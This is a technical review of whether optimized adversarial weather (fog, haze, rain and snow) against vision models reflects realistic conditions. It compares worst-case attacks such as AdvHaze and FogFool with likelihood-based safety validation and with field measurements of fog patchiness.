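At the published settings, the search changes the image only slightly. Twenty steps move the texture by at most 20 levels, and mixing reduces this to about 9.6 levels in the final image. The pixel attacks that Gao and colleagues used for comparison had a limit of 10. The method also blurs the texture slightly after each step, but the last steps are blurred so little that detail only a pixel or two wide can survive. The fog therefore causes most of the visible change but few of the errors, and nearly all the other errors come from a pattern about as strong as a standard pixel attack.

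The objection that such patterns exploit one model's quirks applies less to this attack. Fog optimized against three models together also fooled five models not used in the search, with an average success rate of 51.6% on one collection and 83.7% on the other. Conventional pixel attacks transferred less often. The pattern must therefore exploit a weakness that many models share, but this does not make the fog more likely to occur naturally.

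One response is to give the search fewer parameters to adjust. *A Semantic Decoupling-Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack* describes rain with six, including density and streak length. The search cannot arrange individual drops, and its main stage does not use gradients. Accuracy on 300 photographs still fell sharply for all four tested models, from 97% to 35% for one and from 98% to 58% for another. But the attack also adds patches of light whose positions, sizes and strengths are chosen by the search, and an earlier stage can replace as much as 70% of the image with a layer of rain. Coordinated drops are therefore unlikely to explain these results, but oddly placed light or an extreme amount of rain could.

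### Who would be the adversary?

Searching for the worst case makes sense when someone is trying to cause a failure. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked whether the threats in published work matched any real situation, and concluded that papers on defending models against small image changes had mostly studied "abstract, toy games". In one common example, an attacker subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down instead. Signs also blow over in the wind, so cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

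They were writing about security, but their demand that researchers describe a realistic adversary is also hard to meet for optimized weather, because nobody can arrange 3,000 falling flakes. *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) instead uses settled snow, placing visible patches at chosen points on road signs, which a person could do by hand. A search is a fair model of that person, although covering the sign with a bag would be quicker.

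*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, says that many methods for making models robust assume "narrow and artificial threat models", and contrasts small pixel changes with practical ones such as rain and fog. If the coordination argument is right, optimizing the rain or fog can make the threat artificial again.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, disagreed with part of it and set out a separate view in it. Goodfellow argues that the rarity of errors among all possible images hardly matters against an attacker, because a simple gradient attack usually leads straight to an altered image that fools an undefended model. Without an attacker, the error rate on test data matters most. By that reasoning, the rarity of errors is a good excuse for a model that faces only natural snow, but a weak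 one if someone is attacking it.

Gilmer and colleagues hold that errors found by optimization "are still just errors" and worth removing if possible. Whether removing them would help in real weather depends partly on how many occur only on images that real weather never produces. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, examined this issue in a controlled image-classification task. When they confined the search to images that the task itself could produce, the number of adversarial errors fell by 90%, and the remaining errors resembled ordinary mistakes on difficult images. To repeat the experiment with fog or snow, a tester would first need to know which images real weather can produce.

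## The view that safety claims should rest on how likely conditions are

Limiting a search to weather that can occur would remove the impossible failures, but it would still treat a one-in-a-billion fog like one that forms every November. Engineers who validate aircraft and self-driving cars have long objected to this. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that in many domains a tester can almost always reach a failure, for example by making an oncoming car swerve into the lane too late for anyone to avoid it. Thick enough fog likewise hides any car. On this view, a test should find the most likely failures or measure how often the system fails overall.

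### Three targets for a test

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Optimizing weather belongs to the first task, though the usual goal is to find the greatest loss rather than just any failure.

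Let p(θ) be the probability that the system meets weather settings θ where it operates, and let F be the set of settings that make the model fail. The targets are then

- greatest loss: maximize L(f(R(x, θ)), y) over all θ within the budget
- most likely failure: maximize p(θ) over all θ in F
- failure probability: P = the sum of p(θ) over all θ in F

If the settings vary continuously, p(θ) is a probability density and the sum becomes an integral. A tester can search for the greatest loss without knowing p, but needs p for the other two.

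An invented example shows how far the answers can differ. Suppose a car meets one of six conditions on each trip, and its detector misses a parked lorry whenever the loss exceeds 0.69, meaning that it gives the correct answer a probability below 50%.

| Condition (invented) | Chance per trip | Loss | Lorry missed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear air or thin mist | 98% | 0.1 | No |
| Uniform fog, visibility 150 m | 1.6% | 0.4 | No |
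| Uniform fog, visibility 50 m | 0.2% | 1.2 | Yes |
| Uniform fog, visibility 40 m | 0.12% | 1.6 | Yes |
| Uniform fog, visibility 30 m | 0.08% | 2.3 | Yes |
| Patchy fog with a dense strip across the lorry | 1 in a billion | 9.2 | Yes |

A search for the greatest loss finds the patchy fog, while a search for the most likely failure finds uniform fog with a visibility of 50 metres. Estimating the failure probability gives 0.4%, or one trip in 250.

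A developer would make different repairs depending on which report they received. Fixing the patchy fog would cut the greatest loss from 9.2 to 2.3 but lower the failure probability by only one part in four million. Fixing the 50-metre fog would halve the failure probability but leave the greatest loss at 9.2. The most likely failure is also an incomplete guide to what needs fixing, since half of the missed lorries are in the two denser fogs.

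### Rewarding failure and likelihood together

Lee and colleagues' method, adaptive stress testing, searches for the most likely failure. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Applied to a drive through fog, it would work like this:

1. The search program chooses the next disturbance, such as the fog density for the next second.
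2. The simulator applies it and runs the system under test. It returns the probability of that disturbance, whether the system has failed, and how close it came to failing.
3. At each step, the program earns the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. Rarer disturbances have more negative logarithms, so they cost more.
4. If the drive ends in a failure, the program earns a fixed reward, often zero. If it ends safely, the program pays a penalty that grows with the distance from failure.
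5. The program repeats the drive many times and favours the choices that earned the most.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the highest-scoring failure is the most likely one. For example, a sequence of three disturbances, each with a probability of 0.1, scores −6.9. A sequence with two disturbances at 0.5 and one at 0.001 scores −8.3, so the program ranks the first sequence, which is four times as likely, higher.

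The penalty has to be large. A safe drive made of three disturbances at 0.9 each scores only −0.3 before the penalty. With a penalty of 5, it would still score higher than both failures, and the program would choose ordinary weather that causes no failure.

Corso and colleagues also describe a simpler approach that adds likelihood to the measure of failure. With loss as that measure, the search would maximize L + λp(θ), where the tester chooses the weight λ. In the invented example, this search returns the patchy fog if λ is below about 9.3 and clear air if λ is higher, so it never returns the 50-metre fog. Corso and colleagues give another formula that avoids this problem by counting likelihood only for settings that cause a failure.

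Adaptive stress testing doesn't need the model's gradients. Lee and colleagues used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, to find the most likely ways for two or three aircraft to come dangerously close. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) shows that the method is still in use, including for ships.

Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, applied adaptive stress testing to a perception system in simulated rain. The system uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, instead of a camera. Their simulator removes some of the measured points, shifts others and adds false reflections from raindrops. In rain of 20 to 40 mm per hour, adaptive stress testing found failures in 51.2% of 123 driving scenes. A random search with the same number of trials found failures in 25.1%.

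An adversarial attack that deletes the points a detector relies on most did better, causing failures in 69.1% of scenes, but Delecki and colleagues consider its disturbances unlikely to occur in the real world. They illustrate this with a test on a single vehicle, in which each point has a 10% chance of vanishing. The attack deleted 112 points, while adaptive stress testing deleted only 15, all in one scan, and the system then judged the vehicle to be facing almost the opposite way. Each additional deletion makes a pattern nine times less likely (0.1 against 0.9), so the attack's pattern is far less likely than the one found by adaptive stress testing.

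These percentages count the scenes in which a search succeeded, so they are not failure rates in rain. The testers also chose the rainfall rates, and the likelihoods describe how drops disturb the laser at those rates, not how often such rain falls.

### Why the most likely failure may be untypical

The most likely failure can look quite unlike the failures that happen. Suppose the threshold for an error in the earlier linear model of 3,000 snowflakes is three standard deviations away. The most likely failing snowfall then makes every flake brighter than average by just 0.055 standard deviations. Real snowfalls are never so even, and the ones that cause errors contain the usual mixture of bright and dark flakes, with a slight excess in the harmful direction. The even snowfall can still be used to calculate the failure probability, as Ford and colleagues did for pixel noise, but it is a poor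 example to train on.

The most likely failure also depends on the units used to measure fog. Suppose that the probability density of β is proportional to exp(−β/0.05) and a detector fails whenever β exceeds 0.06 per metre. The most likely failure has a visibility of 50 metres if the tester measures fog by β, but 30 metres if the tester measures it by visibility, because the conversion stretches some parts of the scale more than others. The total probability of failure is the same either way.

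A system may also fail in several unrelated ways. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) therefore argues against generating only one or a few of the most likely failures. It trains a generative model to produce each kind of failure as often as it would occur relative to the others. An older sampling method tested for comparison produced too many examples of one rare kind of failure and too few of others.

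### Estimating the failure probability

The obvious way to estimate a failure probability is to draw conditions at random from p and count the failures. As *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) sets out for simulations in general, the relative variance of the estimate from N trials is

(1 − P) / (P × N)

A typical error of 10% means a relative variance of 0.01, which takes about 25,000 trials when P is 0.4% and about 100 million when P is one in a million. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) used 10 million random trials to get reference values for its test problems.

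Importance sampling needs fewer trials because it tests dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then corrects for the difference. If q(θ) is the probability with which the tester draws a condition, each failure counts as p(θ)/q(θ) of a failure. In the invented example, fog of 50 metres or less makes up 0.4% of trips. A tester could use it in 500 of 1,000 trials, keeping the three densities in their usual proportions. All 500 would fail, and each would count as 0.004/0.5, or 0.008, of a failure. The total is 4 failures in 1,000 trials, which is the correct rate of 0.4%.

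In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues used this kind of weighting to test a neural network that finds runways in camera images during landing. Their search varied the angle of approach and the distance to the runway, but not the weather, and 571 of its 999 simulated images caused a failure. After weighting by how likely each approach was, they estimated a failure probability of 0.58%. At that rate, 999 approaches drawn at random according to their likelihood would have produced about six failures.

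Mapping the conditions in which a system fails is a useful step toward a safety claim based on how likely those conditions are. In *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) edited street photographs to add different amounts of fog, darkness, rain and snow. They recorded where each of three vehicle detectors fell below a required score of 0.65, on a scale that penalizes both missed vehicles and false alarms. For combinations of three effects, their method needed about 69 of the 729 possible tests to accurately locate the boundary between passing and failing conditions.

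YOLO11s, the detector with the best score on clear images, met the requirement in 3,007 of 4,201 conditions, compared with 489 for the weakest, RT-DETR-L. But in the darkest setting with half the maximum fog, YOLO11s was the only one to fall short, scoring 0.643 against 0.667 for RT-DETR-L. A buyer who operates mainly on foggy nights might therefore prefer RT-DETR-L, even though it fails in far more conditions overall. Li and colleagues give every condition equal weight, so their counts are not failure probabilities, but adding up how often each failing condition occurs would give a failure probability.

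### Where the probabilities come from

All of these estimates depend on p, which is often poorly known for extreme weather. Moss and colleagues stress that their result depends largely on which approaches they assumed to be likely. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that estimating the failure rates of reliable components takes large amounts of data, and calls for quantifying the remaining uncertainty.

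The difficulty is greatest in the tail of the distribution, where conditions are too rare to determine from the records how quickly their frequency falls. Two hypothetical fog distributions can be identical for ordinary fog but give very different frequencies for dense fog if one falls exponentially as β rises and the other follows a power law.

| Visibility at or below | Exponential tail | Power-law tail |
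| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 m | 1 hour in 100 | 1 hour in 100 |
| 100 m | 1 hour in 1,000 | 1 hour in 1,000 |
| 50 m | 1 hour in 32,000 | 1 hour in 4,300 |
| 30 m | 1 hour in 3.2 million | 1 hour in 12,500 |

If a detector fails only when visibility is 30 metres or less, its failure probability is about 250 times higher under the power law than under the exponential. Ten years of hourly records from one weather station might distinguish the two, since the power law predicts about seven such hours and the exponential almost none. However, a station's sensor records a single visibility, not how the fog's density varies across the width of a lorry. A tester can therefore make a reasonable estimate for uniform fog, but has almost no basis for assigning a particular patchy fog a probability of one in a billion, or any other figure.

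One response is to use a range of distributions instead of a single one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, define a score as the lowest accuracy under any distribution in a chosen set. They prove that

worst-case accuracy ≤ their score ≤ accuracy under any one distribution in the set

In the invented example, a tester might allow each failing condition to be up to ten times as common as estimated. The failure probability would then be at most 4%, and the patchy fog would still contribute almost nothing. But if the tester allows every possible distribution of weather, one of them produces the patchy fog on every trip, and the score falls to the worst case. Judging safety by likelihood and judging it by the worst case are therefore two ends of one scale, which runs from complete knowledge of the weather to none.

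Wang, Zhang and colleagues also prove that letting the distribution change from image to image can only lower the score or leave it the same. Forbidding such changes is a way to express that weather patterns are not tailored to each photograph. Their experiments used random changes to small images, so someone would still have to work out which weather distributions belong in the set.

### Weather that persists

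Adaptive stress testing usually treats the disturbances at successive moments as independent. But real fog persists, and ignoring this can make a common failure look impossible. Suppose a car fails only after ten consecutive seconds in dense fog, which is present 0.4% of the time. If each second were independent, the chance of ten foggy seconds in a row would be about one in 10²⁴. If the fog normally lasts for minutes, the chance is close to 0.4%.

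The method can handle this if the tester includes the current fog density in the simulator's state. Lee and colleagues' formula allows each disturbance's probability to depend on that state, so staying in dense fog can be likely and suddenly leaving it rare. The tester still needs a realistic model of how fog changes.

The same problem arises when different kinds of condition occur together. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) found that fog density and the sun's height affected object detection more than the other weather settings it tested. Fog often forms overnight and lasts until after sunrise, when the sun is low. Multiplying the separate frequencies of fog and low sun would therefore underestimate how often a car meets both at once.

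### Rare failures and millions of trips

Defenders of worst-case tests can reply that a large fleet eventually meets rare conditions. But over 10 million trips a year, the invented detector would miss a lorry in uniform fog about 40,000 times, while the patchy fog would occur about once a century, so the uniform fog should clearly come first.

The reply is stronger if the patchy fog is one of many such patterns. A million patterns, each with a chance of one in a billion, would together affect one trip in 1,000, or 10,000 trips a year. A search for the most likely failure would still report only the 50-metre fog, and a tester who dismissed each pattern as too rare would miss a fifth of all failures.

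Some failures also do more harm than others, but Lee and colleagues' original reward scores failures only by their likelihood. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) added severity to the reward. For a fleet, the natural measure is expected harm, which multiplies each failure's probability by the damage it does. One missed lorry at motorway speed could then count for more than many missed at walking pace.

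To find out whether rare patterns add up to a significant probability of failure, a tester has to sample the whole range of failures. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) did this for problems with up to 1,200 dimensions. The optimized snowfall of Schmalfuss and colleagues has 24,000 dimensions, and the tester would also need a believable probability for every arrangement of its flakes.

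## Does the failure survive when fog has only a few settings?

Uniform fog needs only two settings, while an optimized snowfall can have 24,000. If models still failed in fog with so few settings, it would be hard to blame a finely coordinated pattern. Gao and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using uniform and patchy versions of their method, AdvHaze. Both versions start from the same haze and use the same kind of search, but the patchy one lets the haze vary more freely across the photograph.

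### Two numbers against two maps

In the uniform version, the search tunes one fog brightness A and one scattering coefficient β for the whole image. In the patchy version, every pixel has its own A and β. Gao and colleagues argue that sunlight can be uneven and air inhomogeneous, but that both quantities change smoothly from place to place in a real photograph. They therefore blur both maps with Gaussian filters, which give the nearest pixels the most weight:

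A = A′ ∗ g₁ and β = β′ ∗ g₂, with |A − 0.9| < ε₁ and |β − 0.1| < ε₂ at every pixel

A′ and β′ are the maps the search adjusts, g₁ and g₂ are the filters, ∗ stands for blurring, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the budgets. All three colour channels share the same A, so the search cannot tint the haze.

At each of the ten steps, the program adds the latest gradient to a running total, then moves every value up or down by 0.01 according to the sign of that total. Since no value can move by more than 0.1, both versions can approach clear air or haze twice as dense as at the start, but only the patchy version can produce both in the same photograph.

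Gao and colleagues attacked four classifiers on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet. The table gives the attack success rate when the search used the tested model itself, and the average rate when it used one of the other three.

| Tested model | Uniform haze, tuned on this model | Uniform haze, tuned on another | Patchy haze, tuned on this model | Patchy haze, tuned on another |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
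| DenseNet-161 | 2.88% | 2.25% | 99.22% | 32.31% |
| ResNet-50 | 5.37% | 3.98% | 99.48% | 35.42% |
| Inception-V3 | 8.15% | 6.35% | 96.40% | 43.11% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 9.07% | 6.67% | 99.95% | 38.50% |

The second collection contains 1,000 images from a 2017 competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference. Uniform haze succeeded on 6.28% to 17.40% of these images, and patchy haze succeeded on more than 99%.

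Every uniform haze is also a possible patchy haze under the same budgets, because blurring a constant map leaves it unchanged. The great majority of failures were found only with patchy haze, and these therefore depend on the haze varying across the image. The uniform search could have missed some failures, since its ten steps visit only ten of the 441 combinations on a grid with the same spacing. But there is no sign that it missed many, because uniform haze tuned on one model never did better against a second model than uniform haze tuned on the second.

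The transfer columns show that when the search used a different model, uniform haze kept about three-quarters of its success rate, while patchy haze kept between a third and a little under half. Uniform haze seems to fool a model mainly because it is haze, and tuning adds only a little. The success of patchy haze depends much more on the network used in the search. Its transferred success rates of 32% to 43% are still far above any rate uniform haze achieved, so different networks must share some weakness to soft patches of light and dark.

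Patchy haze can also change brightness more than Gao and colleagues' 10-level pixel attacks. Where the transmission is 0.37, changing A by 0.1 shifts a pixel by 0.063, or 16 levels, even with β fixed. This makes high success under these conditions less surprising.

### Which images count

Gao and colleagues define the success rate as the number of misclassified images divided by the total. Taken literally, that would count photographs that a model already got wrong in clear air. But the published NIPS percentages don't fit the full set of 1,000 images, since 6.28% of 1,000 is not a whole number. They do fit a total of 701, of which 44 images make 6.28% and 122 make 17.40%. The same total fits all four models, so Gao and colleagues probably kept only the images that all four classified correctly. The ImageNet figures also support this, because ResNet-50 ordinarily misclassifies about a quarter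 of those photographs without any haze, far more than the 5.37% in the table.

If so, the uniform rates measure real new errors, but on photographs that are easier than average. Photographs that were difficult for any of the four models would have been excluded, and haze would probably have caused more errors on them.

More seriously, Gao and colleagues give no failure rate for the starting haze, with A at 0.9 and β at 0.1, before any search. If that haze already fooled MobileNet-V2 on 6% of images, the search would have added only three percentage points, and most of the 9% failure rate would come from unoptimized haze. Testing the starting haze would take one extra run per model.

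### A quality score that cannot recognize haze

Gao and colleagues also scored their images with NIQE, which uses an image's statistics to estimate how natural it looks, without comparing it to the undamaged original. On ImageNet, uniform haze scored about 5.0 and patchy haze about 5.7, where lower is better. The crudest pixel attack, which takes a single large step, scored between 16 and 35.

The scores do not clearly favour haze, because a pixel attack with ten small steps scored between 4.8 and 5.3, better than patchy haze. Another attack scored about 5.0 despite leaving regional noise that Gao and colleagues describe as easy to see, and they accept that NIQE does not measure quality perfectly. NIQE is almost irrelevant to physical plausibility, because it has no information about distance or how fog should thicken with distance. At most, the scores suggest that tuning A and β separately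 across the image leaves a slight statistical trace that uniform haze does not.

### How wide is the blur?

Whether patchy haze is closer to weather or to noise depends on the width of the Gaussian filters, which Gao and colleagues do not give. A filter with a standard deviation of σ pixels averages over roughly 4πσ² pixels, so each map for a 224 by 224 pixel image has about 50,176/(4πσ²) independent patches.

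| Filter width σ | Independent patches, both maps together | Shift from the best pattern, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 pixel | about 8,000 | 89 |
| 5 pixels | about 320 | 18 |
| 20 pixels | about 20 | 4.5 |

The last column applies the earlier calculation for coordinated snowflakes. With the narrowest filter, a random draw would never do as well as the search. With the widest, it would do as well about once in 260,000 tries, which is rare but could happen in a large fleet. Success rates near 100% could therefore mean very different things in these two cases. The most informative test would be to repeat the search with wider and wider filters and record the width at which the success rate begins to fall towards the uniform figure.

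### A scattering coefficient without metres

At first sight, AdvHaze's starting value of β = 0.1 means a visibility of 30 metres, but that holds only if the distances in the renderer are in metres. Gao and colleagues estimated distance with MiDaS, a program that Ranftl, Lasinger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust Monocular Depth Estimation*, trained on a mixture of sources. One source was 3D films, which give relative depth but no true distances. To use such material, Ranftl and colleagues had the program predict inverse depth (large for near objects, small for far ones) and compared each prediction with the correct answer only after adjusting for scale and shift. If p is the program's output, the true distance d obeys

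1/d = a·p + b

where a and b are unknown and can differ from one photograph to the next. *MiDaS v3.1* (2023), a later version, still leaves the scale unknown and potentially the shift as well.

An example shows why both matter. Take a near object with p = 1 and a far one with p = 0.1.

| Unknown values | Near object | Far object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a = 0.1, b = 0 | 10 m | 100 m |
| a = 0.01, b = 0 | 100 m | 1,000 m |
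| a = 0.08, b = 0.02 | 10 m | 36 m |

A scale error, like the one between the first two rows, is fairly harmless because a different β produces the same picture. A shift error, like the one between the first and third rows, changes how much farther away one object is than the other. With β at 0.1 per metre, the far object would keep 0.005% of its light at 100 metres but 2.8% at 36. No single β can correct that for the whole scene, so even the "uniform" haze in AdvHaze may not match any uniform haze that could have existed in front of the camera.

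The 3% to 9% therefore cannot be matched to particular visibilities. ImageNet is also poorly suited to this experiment because many of its photographs show something close to the camera. In fog with a true visibility of 30 metres, a dog two metres away keeps 82% of its contrast. Street photographs with laser-measured distances would work much better. A tester could run the same two-number search on them and report how often the model fails at each visibility.

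### Fog that starts as a texture

*Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* calls its fog physically plausible, and the claim is easy to check from its formulas. Its method, FogFool, attacks classifiers of aerial photographs.

1. The program lays a grid over the image, gives each grid point a random direction, and interpolates between them to produce a texture of Perlin noise.
2. It adds six such textures, called octaves. Each has twice the detail of the one before and half the strength, so the sixth has 1/32 of the strength of the first.
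3. It mixes the result, C, with white, and then blends this fog layer F with the photograph I:

F = 0.8·C + 0.2

H = 0.6·F + 0.4·I

4. It runs the 20 one-level search steps on C, blurring C after each with a Gaussian filter 0.7 pixels wide.

The fog stops being procedural at step 4, where FogFool edits the finished Perlin texture with a separate value for each pixel and colour channel. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that gives it 150,528 free parameters, as many as an ordinary pixel attack has. The directions at the grid points completely determine a Perlin texture, so a search over those directions would always return another Perlin texture. An earlier cloud attack by Ma and colleagues, which the paper cites, searches over a network that generates the noise's gradients, so "procedural" describes it better.

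The repeated blur restrains the search by an amount one can calculate. If every round pushes C by one level in the same wave-like pattern of light and dark, the final shift depends on the width of the wave. Each image in UC Merced, one of FogFool's two collections, covers about 78 metres of ground from side to side, so widths in pixels also convert to distances on the ground.

| Width of one light-and-dark cycle | On the ground | Share left after one blur | Shift in the final image |
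| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 pixels | 0.7 m | 18% | 0.1 levels |
| 4 pixels | 1.4 m | 55% | 0.6 levels |
| 8 pixels | 2.8 m | 86% | 2.8 levels |
| 16 pixels | 5.6 m | 96% | 6.6 levels |
| 32 pixels | 11 m | 99% | 8.7 levels |

The finest detail nearly disappears, and most of the pattern's strength lies in patches a few metres wide. This supports the paper's description of the fog as coarser than ordinary adversarial noise. It also fits a test in which the images first went through a filter that removes fine detail. FogFool still succeeded on 68.3% of images against DenseNet-121, compared with 22.8% and 23.8% for two pixel attacks. (The comparison flatters FogFool somewhat, since its images also contain a thick layer of fog, and the paper does not give the error rate for unoptimized fog after the same filter.)

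### Brighter patches, equally visible ground

As real fog thickens, it both adds light and hides the ground. FogFool's formula separates these effects. It gives the photograph a weight of 0.4 whatever the value of C, so the ground keeps 40% of its contrast under every part of the fog. In the scattering model, this means that the transmission is 0.4 everywhere and only the fog's brightness and colour vary.

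A faint patch where C is 0.3 adds 0.26 to the brightness of the image, and a heavy-looking one where C is 0.9 adds 0.55. Real fog with a brightness of 0.8 would have to let through 67% of the ground's light to add the first amount and 31% to add the second, but FogFool shows the ground equally well through both patches. Uneven sunlight on an even layer of fog could produce something similar, but the sunlight would have to vary over a few metres and follow the pattern that the search selected.

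The overall density is more believable. Fog 46 metres deep with a horizontal visibility of 150 metres would give a camera looking straight down a transmission of 0.4. The paper chose this density by raising the fog's share of the image from 0 to 0.9 without optimization. Its authors found the fog plausible up to a share of 0.6, beyond which accuracy fell sharply and the fog obscured the scene. This procedure tests the realism of the starting fog, but the paper reports no test with other viewers and no realism measure for the pattern that the search adds afterwards.

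FogFool can also make a model give a specific wrong answer chosen in advance, and did so on 97.67% of the UC Merced images and 99.93% of those in the other collection, NWPU-RESISC45. Fog that merely hid the ground could not steer a model to a chosen label this reliably, so the added pattern must contain information that leads the model to that label. The UC Merced figure is slightly above the 96.79% for causing any error at all. Since every targeted success is also an error, the search for any error must have missed some failures.

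FogFool's advantage in transfer is also uneven. On UC Merced, it averages 51.6%, only one point above the best pixel attack at 50.6%. Without AlexNet, the oldest of the five unseen models, FogFool falls behind, 53.4% to 58.4%. On NWPU-RESISC45, it beat every pixel attack on all five models. Some of the errors FogFool causes may come from the fog layer alone, which the pixel attacks lack.

### How patchy real fog is

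Both attacks need fog that varies over metres or tens of metres within a single photograph. Most fog measurements cover much larger distances.

Seliga, Hazen and Burnley, in *Homogeneity Properties of Runway Visibility in Fog at Chicago O'Hare International Airport*, analysed 14 dense fogs between 1998 and 2000, using sensors 1.2 to 2.7 kilometres apart along the runways. They divided the highest scattering coefficient along a runway by the lowest at the same time. The median ratio was between 1.1 and 2.0 for most runways and fogs, though it reached 4.9 in one event. Closer sensors generally agreed better, with readings differing by more than a factor of 2.7 about 8% of the time at 1.2 kilometres and about 19% at 2 kilometres.

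The O'Hare data also give a rough upper limit for fog density. The highest reading in each event ranged from 0.018 to 0.089 per metre, equivalent to visibilities of 166 to 34 metres. If AdvHaze's distances were in metres, its starting haze would be denser than any of these fogs.

Lestringant and Bergot (2021), in *Analysis of Small-Scale Spatial Variability of Fog at Paris Charles de Gaulle*, used twelve visibility sensors and confirmed that about half of all fog at the airport is thin and heterogeneous. A tester who assumes that fog is always uniform would therefore be wrong about half the time, at least over an area the size of an airport.

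There is less evidence for shorter distances. Wang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Microphysics and Optical Attenuation in Fog*, measured coastal fog in California with two instruments, one sampling a tenth of a litre of air and the other a path of 600 metres. Where their ranges overlapped, the two gave consistent visibilities. That suggests the fog was fairly even, but the readings were one-minute averages, which could hide small patches, since a wind of 2 metres per second carries 120 metres of fog past a sensor in a minute. In a fog they observed in Newfoundland, denser patches lasted 10 to 25 minutes in a mean wind of 6.2 metres per second. The patches were therefore roughly 4 to 9 kilometres long, far too large to cover only one headlight.

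The matched photographs of Ancuti and colleagues show haze within 30 metres of the camera, but they cannot fill the gap because the team used a fan to spread the artificial haze as evenly as possible. *Small-scale structure of radiation fog* (Bergot, 2013) reports a computer simulation with a 2-metre horizontal grid, in which small stripes appeared in the middle of the fog layer while it was forming. Such stripes might be visible in a photograph, but this grid cannot reproduce anything narrower than a few metres.

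The finest measurements come from clouds, which are physically similar to fog. In *Spectral Density of Cloud Liquid Water Content at High Frequencies*, Gerber, Jensen and colleagues (2001) used an aircraft instrument to measure cloud water every few centimetres. Down to about 5 metres, most of their measurements followed a −5/3 law, in which variations in water content get steadily weaker at smaller scales. Earlier work they cite found the same law from about 10 metres up to 10 kilometres. Below 5 metres, many of the clouds varied more than the law predicts, probably because dry air had mixed in from outside.

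Clouds have still finer structure. *Fine Structure of Cloud Droplet Concentration as Seen from the Fast-FSSP Measurements* reports clumps of droplets about 1 centimetre across throughout 57 clouds. They would hardly affect a camera image, because a line of sight 30 metres long passes through about 3,000 clumps. If the clumps' densities varied independently by 30%, the average density along the line would vary by only 0.5%.

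### What limit the measurements would justify

Under a −5/3 law, the typical difference between two points grows with the cube root of the distance between them, so points 1,000 times closer together differ by about a tenth as much. Applying this to the O'Hare fogs gives a rough idea of how much β should vary within a photograph. The table treats the runway ratios as if they applied at 1.5 kilometres.

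| Distance between two points | Ratio of β in a typical fog | Ratio of β in the patchiest event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 km | 1.5 | 4.9 |
| 150 m | 1.21 | 2.1 |
| 15 m | 1.09 | 1.4 |
| 1.5 m | 1.04 | 1.17 |

The dark car in the earlier example is 10 metres away in fog with β = 0.1 per metre, and its headlights are about 1.5 metres apart. If the fog were 4% denser along the whole line of sight to one headlight, equally dark paint beside the two lights would differ by about 2 brightness levels out of 255. In the patchiest event, the difference would be about 9 levels. Both figures are on the high side, because the two lines of sight meet at the camera and pass through much of the same air. But a search that can set β anywhere from 0 to 0.2 at each pixel can create a difference of 132 levels.

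FogFool's pattern exceeds the typical limit by less. In a cycle 16 pixels wide, the lightest and darkest points are 2.8 metres apart and differ by about 13 levels. Over ground with a brightness of 0.3, real fog of the same average density would typically vary by about 2 levels over that distance, and by about 8 in the patchiest event. Averaging through the depth of the fog would reduce both figures for real fog. The pattern's strength is therefore implausible in ordinary fog but not absurd in very patchy fog, where its arrangement is the stronger objection.

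These measurements imply a different limit from the one in either attack. A Gaussian filter removes everything below a certain size and leaves broader patches almost unchanged. Clouds have structure at every size down to centimetres, but the smaller structure is weaker. A realistic perturbation set would therefore give the search a large budget for patches 100 metres wide and a much smaller one for patches 1 metre wide.

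The numbers could be quite wrong for fog on the ground. They combine a law measured in clouds with readings from runway sensors more than a kilometre apart, and they describe typical differences, so they are of little use for the sharp edge of a drifting fog bank. Limiting the fog to a small amount of fine detail may also fail to stop an attack, since pixel attacks often work with only 4 levels.

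A safer design would draw the small patches at random from the measured law and let the search tune only the average density, the overall patchiness, and the position and sharpness of one edge. With so few settings, a tester could check most combinations without gradients and repeat each one with new random patches to see whether the failure depends on the settings or on one particular pattern.

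## Does the failure survive when particles and blur obey geometry and motion?

Uniform haze caused few failures because a single formula sets the haze at each pixel from its distance. Snow, rain and blur also follow physical rules. A snowflake has to disappear behind a nearby post, reappear slightly lower in the next video frame, and share its wind and light with the flakes around it. Blur has to come from one lens or one movement. The more of these rules a renderer enforces, the less freedom a search has to tailor a pattern to the model.

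### Snow that moves between two frames

The optimized snow of Schmalfuss and colleagues follows many of these rules. They tested programs that estimate optical flow, the movement of every pixel between two consecutive video frames. *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) defines optical flow as the true motion of visible surfaces, projected onto the image.

A flow program outputs an arrow for each pixel. The endpoint error is the distance between the tips of two arrows for the same pixel, averaged over the image. Suppose a program estimates that a point moves 6 pixels right in clear air, but 2 pixels right and 3 pixels down in snow. The arrows differ by 4 pixels horizontally and 3 vertically, so the error at that point is √(4² + 3²) = 5 pixels.

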